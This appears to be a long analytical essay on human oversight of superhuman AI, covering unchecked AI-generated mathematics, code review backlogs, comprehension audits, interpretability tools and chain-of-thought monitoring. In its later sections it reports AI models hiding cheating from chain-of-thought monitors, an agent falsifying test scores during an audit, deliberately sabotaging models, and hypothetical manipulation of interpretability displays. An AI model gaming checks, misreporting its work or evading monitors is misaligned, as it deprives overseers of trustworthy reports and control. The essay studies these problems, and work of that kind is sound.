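The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland, citing the norms of open science, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Reviewers have a practical reason to want them too.

Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but unsound proof for each of the other 3,700. A screening process that keeps every sound proof and rejects 98% of the unsound ones would let 74 unsound proofs through, so about a fifth of the published proofs would be wrong. If the model had solved 300 of only 400 problems, the same screening would let through two unsound proofs, and fewer than 1% of the published proofs would be wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know how many attempts failed, or how the developer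 filtered them, can't tell how likely a published proof is to be wrong before checking it.

Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which are highly specific or run against what experts believed, according to Infobae. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people no longer always choose which theorems are worth proving, a decision that automatic proof checking was supposed to leave to them.

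### What mathematicians have checked since

By late November, no one had published a tally of which unformalised results had survived expert review. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted has not endorsed the findings. It called the release the start of a process and said people need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

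One of the more important results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work. But mathematicians had not yet verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the interview. If other mathematicians build on such a result before anyone has checked it, an error could spread through their papers, as the sign error did through OpenAI's.

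Also in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. 72news.ru, citing the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, reports that researchers verified it within about a week. This second-hand report isn't enough to establish that the proof is correct. If the report is accurate, though, even a proof of an important, long-open problem can be verified quickly.

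### What a Lean proof leaves for people to check

Besides reading the formal statement and its definitions, a person should check the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. A Lean file can add its own axioms. If someone declared the inequality on page 31 an axiom, Lean would accept the whole proof with the gap still in it. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing argument. Checking for both takes very little time, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind the placeholder.

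A Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, and a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a proof that no machine has checked.

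The third difficulty is that a company may claim more than its formal statement contains. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. A million-dollar prize requires a proof of both existence and a mass gap, which roughly means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private at first because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. They released the Lean code first and the manuscript in late November. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post highly critical of the announcement, the committee's assessment of the Yang–Mills material was mainly a check that the code matches the claims in words.

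An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the formal result is weaker than OpenAI implied. OpenAI had presented existence as part of the prize problem. But the problem's official description does not accept "weak existence", which a compactness argument can establish, unless the proof also shows that the resulting theory has properties such as a mass gap. According to the post, OpenAI's model proved only weak existence.

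This is only one critic's reading, but if it is right, the Lean proof could be valid and the announcement still misleading. Finding the discrepancy required expert knowledge of the problem but didn't require following 1,147 pages of argument. A specialist could therefore give useful feedback on whether a result answers the question without knowing how the model proved it.

Developers can't produce a Lean proof of everything at once, because formalisation can be an enormous project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work went into formalising a deep theorem that the proof relied on. Formalisation should take less work as libraries of formal mathematics grow, but results that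 draw on unformalised theory will probably be among the last to be checked by machine.

### Separating time, ability and bad writing

Suppose 420 of OpenAI's manuscripts need a human referee, and each takes a specialist 40 hours. Refereeing them all would take 16,800 hours, or a little over eight years of full-time work. The world's mathematicians could easily find that much time between them, but only a few may know enough to referee a given manuscript, and they would have to put aside their own research to do it.

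Some reviewers who did make time couldn't understand what they read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

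The mathematicians seem to lack the ability to follow these papers, but the papers may just be badly written. A clear rewrite would help show which. If Lee's colleague could follow the new version, the obstacle was the writing. If he and other specialists still couldn't follow it after several months, that would be much better evidence that the mathematics was beyond them. OpenAI has promised clearer writing in future releases, so mathematicians may be able to test this.

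Bad writing is a problem for human feedback because experts might reject sound proofs that are poorly written. The usual worry is the opposite, that smooth prose will lead evaluators to approve a flawed proof. If Sutherland is right that most of the manuscripts are correct or fixable, using first impressions like Bauerschmidt's as training labels would have given some correct mathematics bad marks. Training on those labels might make the next system a better writer, but it would teach it little about which proofs are sound.

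Lee also asked a public OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release. It called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This verdict alone doesn't help her much, because the model could have found a real mistake or failed to follow a stronger system's proof. A reply that named a step she could check herself would help far more, as in the critiques proposed for scalable oversight.

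On present evidence, reviewers seem to struggle mostly because they have too little time and the work is poorly explained. Hansen's team needed only a month to find the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code, and people have identified weaknesses in the Yang–Mills announcement. The Hodge proof is more likely to be beyond reviewers' ability, since a specialist who cares about the result doubts that anyone understands it. But he was speaking less than two months after its release, and major proofs by people can take years to review.

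### Software that its developers no longer read

AI companies face a similar backlog in their own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

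A study of leading open-source AI projects found that they were producing more code while human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. A drop in comments could mean that the code has improved or that nobody is reading it, and these have opposite implications for safety.

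Statements by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that people are reading less code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher says that people now have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced, although they still read the code themselves a model generation or so ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes from people who chose to speak, but they are consistent with the fall in comments.

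Relying on AI can also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI weakened their understanding of the concepts and their skill at reading and debugging code, without making them significantly faster on average. If the same happens at AI companies, people who stop reviewing code because there is too much of it may later be unable to review it even when they have the time.

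Formal approval can continue even when reviewers can't keep up with the work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The definition doesn't require that person to understand what they approve. Their approval would look the same in the company's records whether they had studied the work or glanced at it, but approval after a glance would be a poor source of feedback.

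### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. An audit covers a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to how a company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions, but no single person has to know everything.

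Independent auditors embedded in the company would choose contributions at random, by importance, or because of signs that nobody had reviewed them. The auditors would study the work before calling in the people responsible at short notice, so that those people couldn't fill gaps in their knowledge beforehand. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Those responsible would explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what the experiments found. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers, and they would have to disclose anything they learned only after the work was finished.

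A single critical gap in the team's knowledge would fail the audit. The company would then have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team fixed the problem. An executive would be responsible for getting it fixed by a deadline. If a unit failed repeatedly, or failed on a critical system, it would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. The team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force meanwhile. The company would not discipline individual staff, because the audit's purpose is to discover what people don't understand.

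The company wouldn't have to audit everything. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but can easily miss a single badly understood experiment.

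The proposal addresses reviewers' lack of time more directly than their lack of ability. To avoid failing audits, a company would have to give its staff time to study what its AI systems produce, or slow the systems down. Work that nobody could understand would fail every audit, and the company would have to stop depending on it. The audits would then slow superhuman research without making anyone better at judging it. Competitors that held no audits could keep going, so a company might be reluctant to adopt audits unless others did too.

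Understanding a piece of work also doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A team might explain an experiment perfectly while sharing a false assumption with the auditors, the kind of correlated error that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The audits require no more explanation of why a model behaves as it does than is normal in the industry, so they don't reduce the transparency problem.

Another proposal, by Chan and colleagues (2026), is to measure directly whether oversight catches mistakes. A company would instruct an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and see whether its normal oversight noticed. Bodkin and colleagues describe the test as mainly for automated oversight, but a company could try it on human reviewers too. If it planted errors in new work, it could check whether reviewers caught them, even if nobody knew whether the rest of the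 work was right. The result would be less informative about mistakes that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

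## Whether a person could follow a superhuman system's reasoning

A machine check can confirm that the forty-page proof is sound, but it doesn't solve the transparency problem. To judge whether the system that found the proof would reason well about a pension plan, which no machine can check, the mathematician would have to follow its internal reasoning. That takes three things:

- *Access*: she can obtain the internal states that produced the work.
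- *Translation*: someone or something expresses those states in concepts that she has or could learn.
- *Comprehension*: she understands the translation quickly enough to use it.

### Access to the internal states

AI developers can record every number a model computes, change any of them and run it again. Yet nobody can say precisely why a model produces one word rather than another when it summarises a document, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

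A network's reasoning is hard to follow partly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worries that AI is advancing too quickly to leave that much time.

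A brain-computer interface wouldn't help. It would send the mathematician the same numbers faster, but she would be no better at interpreting them. If the numbers could be translated into something she understood, she could read the translation on a screen instead.

A mathematician connected to a superhuman system would need corrections while learning to understand its signals, and nobody could supply them for reasoning that no person understands. A supporter might reply that brains are good at learning new codes. People with cochlear implants, for example, learn to understand speech from the implant's signals, usually after months of practice. But they are learning to hear a language that they or those around them already speak, and they soon find out in conversation when they have misheard.

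niplav's suggestion that a connected person could catch undesirable reasoning in real time concerns *approval-directed* systems, which act according to what their overseer would approve of. It presupposes that the device delivers the system's thoughts in human terms and that the person can keep up with a system that drafts a proof in a minute. It also presupposes that bad reasoning looks bad as it happens, which a subtle gap in a proof does not.

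With a good translation, a recording might serve the mathematician better than a live connection, because she could pause it. niplav also warns that a system that understood both human psychology and the tool used to display its internals could alter its own weights so that the display manipulated the viewer, perhaps by showing signs that the system was suffering from a lack of freedom.

### Interpretability as models become more capable

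The translation might become easier for a while as models improve, and then harder. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a hypothesis that he attributes to Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. The hypothesis has four stages:

1. Very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression has one coefficient for each input, and anyone can read them.
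2. Somewhat larger models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
3. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours.
4. Beyond human ability, their concepts stay crisp but become alien, so people find them harder to understand again.

A weak image model might recognise dogs by a mixture of fur texture and the grass behind them, while a stronger one has something close to the ordinary concept of a dog. Olah had seen this kind of improvement in image models, finding InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, less capable AlexNet. The fourth stage was a conjecture about systems that did not exist, and it might arrive at different times for different subjects.

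Olah was more optimistic than many of his colleagues about the first three stages. He thought that with enough work, researchers could turn a neural network into understandable code that matched what the network did. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Engineers understand the kernel as a group, with each knowing only parts of it, and that understanding takes years to build.

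Hubinger doubts that the final fall in interpretability is inevitable. He thinks it comes from assuming that the human overseer has no help. With an *amplified* overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, he thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high point. An assistant that understood an alien concept could break it down into ideas the mathematician knows, or apply it for her and tell her whether the system's reasoning relied on a false step.

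This is the most promising reply to the transparency problem, because it doesn't require any person to learn everything the system has learned. But if the mathematician can't understand the concept herself, she needs some reason to believe what the assistant tells her about it.

### Shared and alien concepts

How much translation a person would need to follow a superhuman system's reasoning depends on whether capable systems tend to arrive at the concepts people use. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that many of them will, an idea known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone outside the box can predict most of what matters to them from its temperature, pressure and volume. Discovering those quantities would help any system predict the gas with little computation. If much of the world can be summarized this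 way, systems with very different designs should find many of the same summaries.

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks in 2024. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* holds that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. The researchers tested this on captioned pictures by comparing which pictures an image model treats as similar with which captions a language model treats as similar. Better language models agreed more with the image models. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that the two models' choices match exactly, and it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is noise.

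Chess provides more direct evidence that machines and people share concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. The network had none of these concepts when training began, so they must have emerged because they are useful for playing chess.

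Cheung (2026) argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* that resemblance to human thinking is a good sign of competence only up to human level, and that beyond that level, forcing a system to process information as people do could limit its ability. His example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move, and it helped AlphaGo win.

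Move 37 shows that a superhuman system can produce surprising work, but it doesn't show that people can't understand the system's concepts. A program that calculates further ahead than a person can may reach an unfamiliar move from a familiar concept. Cheung recommends judging systems by whether they achieve the goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries, and accepting that they may think differently. This is sensible for a game that ends the same afternoon, but the outcome of the pension plan won't be known for forty years.

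The two hypotheses also conflict less than they seem to. If networks converge on an accurate model of reality, and people's model is inaccurate in some areas, the networks will become more like one another and less like people in those areas. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* therefore considers different kinds of concept separately. Concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become alien, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are much more likely to change. Physicists today think about matter very differently from the ancient Greeks, although their idea of a dog is about the same. The essay also predicts that advanced systems will invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, as people did with the pawn in chess.

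Developing and using new concepts takes computation, and not every problem needs them. For example, a person can aim a cannon without quantum mechanics. But a better concept can make a hard problem easy, so a system that works on hard problems has good reason to develop new concepts.

By this division, the mathematician's case is harder than the pension plan, because new mathematics consists almost entirely of theoretical concepts. Much of the pension plan concerns wages, old age and poverty, and a system's concepts for these may stay recognisable.

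### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept that nobody has today. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero and four top chess grandmasters. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it selected from weaker lines it had evaluated. They kept only the patterns that a less trained version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

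Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied similar positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried a new set. All four did better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that goes beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp".

This is the best evidence that people can learn a superhuman system's internal concepts. The grandmasters could pick up the idea from example positions without anyone first defining it, which matters because a concept unfamiliar to people may have no name.

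The study also had only four players, too few to rule out practice or luck as part of the improvement. It tested only concepts that the researchers had selected for being teachable, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Finding AlphaZero's move in a new position is good evidence that a player learned something, but the player might have learned to recognise where such moves occur without understanding why they work.

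The students were also among the best in the world and had to study before they improved. People might therefore keep learning from superhuman systems and become better evaluators while always being some way behind, which falls well short of following a system's reasoning as it happens.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If people can't learn a system's concepts in time, they could ask it questions in ordinary language and rely on the answers. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how this could go wrong. They called the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent knowledge" is information that a model represents internally but doesn't output.

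The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted footage and approve the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor may well have to represent the theft, even though the footage looks normal.

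The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and reports that.

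The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers when people are right. If the thief has made the camera show the diamond still in place, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and a thief fools them in 100. The direct translator agrees with 9,900 of the labels, or 99%, and the human simulator agrees with all of them, so training to match the labels favours the human simulator. If the developers removed every mistaken label, both reporters would score 100%, so the labels would give no reason to prefer either.

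Weak-to-strong training has the same problem, because the strong model can learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes. The mathematician would face it too if she trained a reporter on lemmas she can check and then asked it whether the step on page 31 is valid. The reporter might output what the system represents about the step, or it might predict what a mathematician like her would conclude after reading the page. The second answer would be useless to her, because she could have reached it without the reporter.

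One way to favour the direct translator is to penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, on the theory that simulating a person takes more computation than looking up a fact. That may be true when the predictor represents the diamond simply and recognisably. If it uses alien concepts, translating them could take more computation than imitating a person, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. Christiano and his co-authors considered many such strategies and could describe a situation in which each might fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that every reporter would be a human simulator.

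*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that a working reporter later breaks because the system develops new concepts. For example, a system that once represented the diamond as a single object might come to represent it in terms of unfamiliar physics. The reporter would keep answering, and people might not notice that its answers had become meaningless.

Hubinger's amplified overseer depends on solving this problem, because each AI assistant reports on something the person can't see. Debate might help by rewarding a second assistant for exposing a false report, but only if that assistant can put its objection in a form the person can check.

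### What chains of thought leave out

A chain of thought needs no translator because the system writes it in human language, but it may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when another option was correct. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for A.

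Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints about the answer to questions, then looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both did so less often on a harder set of questions, which is a bad sign for superhuman work.

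These tests may underestimate how much chains of thought reveal about difficult reasoning. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it has to write out the intermediate results of a long calculation because it does only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require a written chain of thought. On this view, a developer can learn a lot from the text as long as the system needs to write in order to reason.

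A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

New model designs could make systems less dependent on written reasoning. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a network that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less alarmed by the effect on Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning steps were completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains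 of thought monitorable.

Even a chain of thought that accurately reports a system's reasoning can only put it into terms people understand when the ideas fit into human language. A superhuman mathematician might write down every step it took, but a person could need a year to learn a new concept defined in the second line.

### Concepts a model could put into words

Researchers can also look inside the network for thoughts it hasn't written down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token (a word or part of a word). The J-lens estimates which words *h* makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text:

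lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J is a table of numbers that describes how a small change in *h* affects the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied prompts. "Norm" rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a list that a person can read. Averaging over many prompts picks out ideas the model could express in general, rather than words it is about to output in one particular text.

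One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a calculation that required the model to work out 21, then 42, then 49, the three numbers reached the top of the J-lens list in that order at successive layers.

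This is much better evidence than a model's own explanation, because changing the internal pattern changed the result. So a person can sometimes read a step of silent reasoning and confirm that the model used it.

### What lies outside the readable part

The patterns that the J-lens can read make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer. Even for a single concept, about 93% of the variation in the model's representation lay outside the J-space.

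Variation is a poor guide to importance, though. In another test, with 90 two-step questions, the answers depended mostly on the smaller, readable part of the representation of the hidden intermediate step. The researchers divided that representation into the part inside the J-space, which is the readable part, and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented swaps of the rest from affecting the J-space indirectly.

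The J-space matters much less for tasks the model has practised heavily. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines at about the right width with no character count in the J-space, though the count appeared there when someone asked for it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that with the J-space removed, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

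This division should worry anyone who hopes to follow a superhuman system's reasoning. Practice makes human skills automatic too, and a strong chess player sees a good move before she can explain it. A system trained on millions of proofs might practise the inferences at which it most outperforms people until they bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way.

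Models can also give wrong accounts of their automatic processing. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), point to earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model adds numbers. The model's account of its method had little to do with how it got the result. Dehaene and Naccache note that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour. A superhuman system might therefore be sincere, in whatever sense applies to it, and still be unable to tell the mathematician how it found a proof.

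The J-lens has other limits that matter for alien concepts. Each pattern corresponds to one token, so it can identify only ideas with a short human name, and even "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The researchers have methods for longer phrases, but a concept nobody has named would still be hard to recognise. The J-lens also produces a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the ideas relate. This is a serious omission for a proof, since "A implies B" and "B implies A" contain the same words. At some points in the network, the researchers can't make sense of the top words.

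Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on an open model for the same collection of commentaries. He thinks there is strong evidence that these models have a working memory, and he expects the J-lens to help researchers form hypotheses about why a model did something. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, as he says basically every interpretability method does. On some of his test questions, replacing the final answer's pattern worked about as well as replacing the intermediate step's, so those cases didn't clearly show two-step reasoning.

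Reading the system's reasoning would also take a long time. If the mathematician read the top ten words at each of 25 layers for a proof of 20,000 words, she would have to read five million words, counting one token per word. At 250 words a minute, that would take her about 333 hours. Much of this would be repetitive, and Dehaene and Naccache report that the J-space seems to hold only about six coherent ideas at once. But someone would have to condense the material, and if an AI system did it, she would again be relying on a report of the reasoning.

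The J-lens has been more useful for finding signs of bad intentions than for checking difficult work. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but instead edited a file of test scores, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the false values. In a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared there even when its output looked unremarkable. These readouts could help distinguish deliberate deception from honest error, but they can't reveal an honest error, because a system that has missed a gap in its work has no thought about that gap to read.

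### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

If people can read some of a system's reasoning, they can use their judgements of it to train the system. Hubinger describes Olah's hope that interpretability tools would let people give feedback on how a model makes decisions as well as on its output, much as teachers ask students to show their work. A system that reached the right answer for a bad reason would then lose reward, and training might steer away from models nobody could interpret. However, Olah and his co-authors had already warned that optimising a model to look right in their interface might lead to the model fooling them.

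Suppose a system cheats on 10 tasks out of 100, and a monitor flags the 8 cases where its chain of thought reveals the cheating. If the developer then penalises flagged reasoning during training, the system can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by revealing less. If it ends up cheating on 5 tasks and revealing only 1, the number of flags falls from 8 to 1, but cheating only halves. The number of cheats the monitor misses doubles, from 2 to 4.

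In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that was cheating on coding tasks. A monitor with access to the model's chain of thought caught far more of the cheating than one with access only to its actions. Adding the monitor's judgment to the reward helped at first, but with more training the model learned to keep its intentions out of the chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate. To keep the chain of thought informative, Baker's team recommended that developers consider leaving it out of the reward, even if the model then behaves somewhat worse.

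The same argument applies to human evaluators. If the mathematician rewarded chains of thought that seemed careful, she would get more text that seems careful. She can still reward correct steps where she can check them, but she would be rewarding the other steps for seeming careful, and the chain of thought would become another piece of work she can't judge.

Training can change more than the appearance of a system's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on model-written reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. On transcripts in which an AI agent had planted a software bug and presented it as a discovery, the model's average score for dishonesty in reporting the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" had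 become more common in its J-space, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the score rose back to 0.22. A second test measured whether the model would follow hidden instructions to deceive users, and there suppressing the patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

The new patterns therefore caused much of the improvement in behaviour. The researchers could establish this because they had a separate measure of honesty and knew that the bug was fake. If nobody could check a system's work, a developer who trained it until the right words appeared would have no such measure and couldn't tell whether the system had become more honest or its J-space had only come to look honest.

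Some selection pressure remains even if developers never use interpretability in training. Olah's first use for the tools was to inspect a finished model, discard it if it had learned something dangerous, and try again. Suppose half of all trained models are dangerous and the inspection catches 90% of those without ever rejecting a safe one. About 9% of the models that pass will be dangerous, or 33% if the inspection catches only half. Retrying until a model passes selects for both safe models and dangerous ones that the tools can't read, and alien concepts would make these unreadable dangerous models more common.
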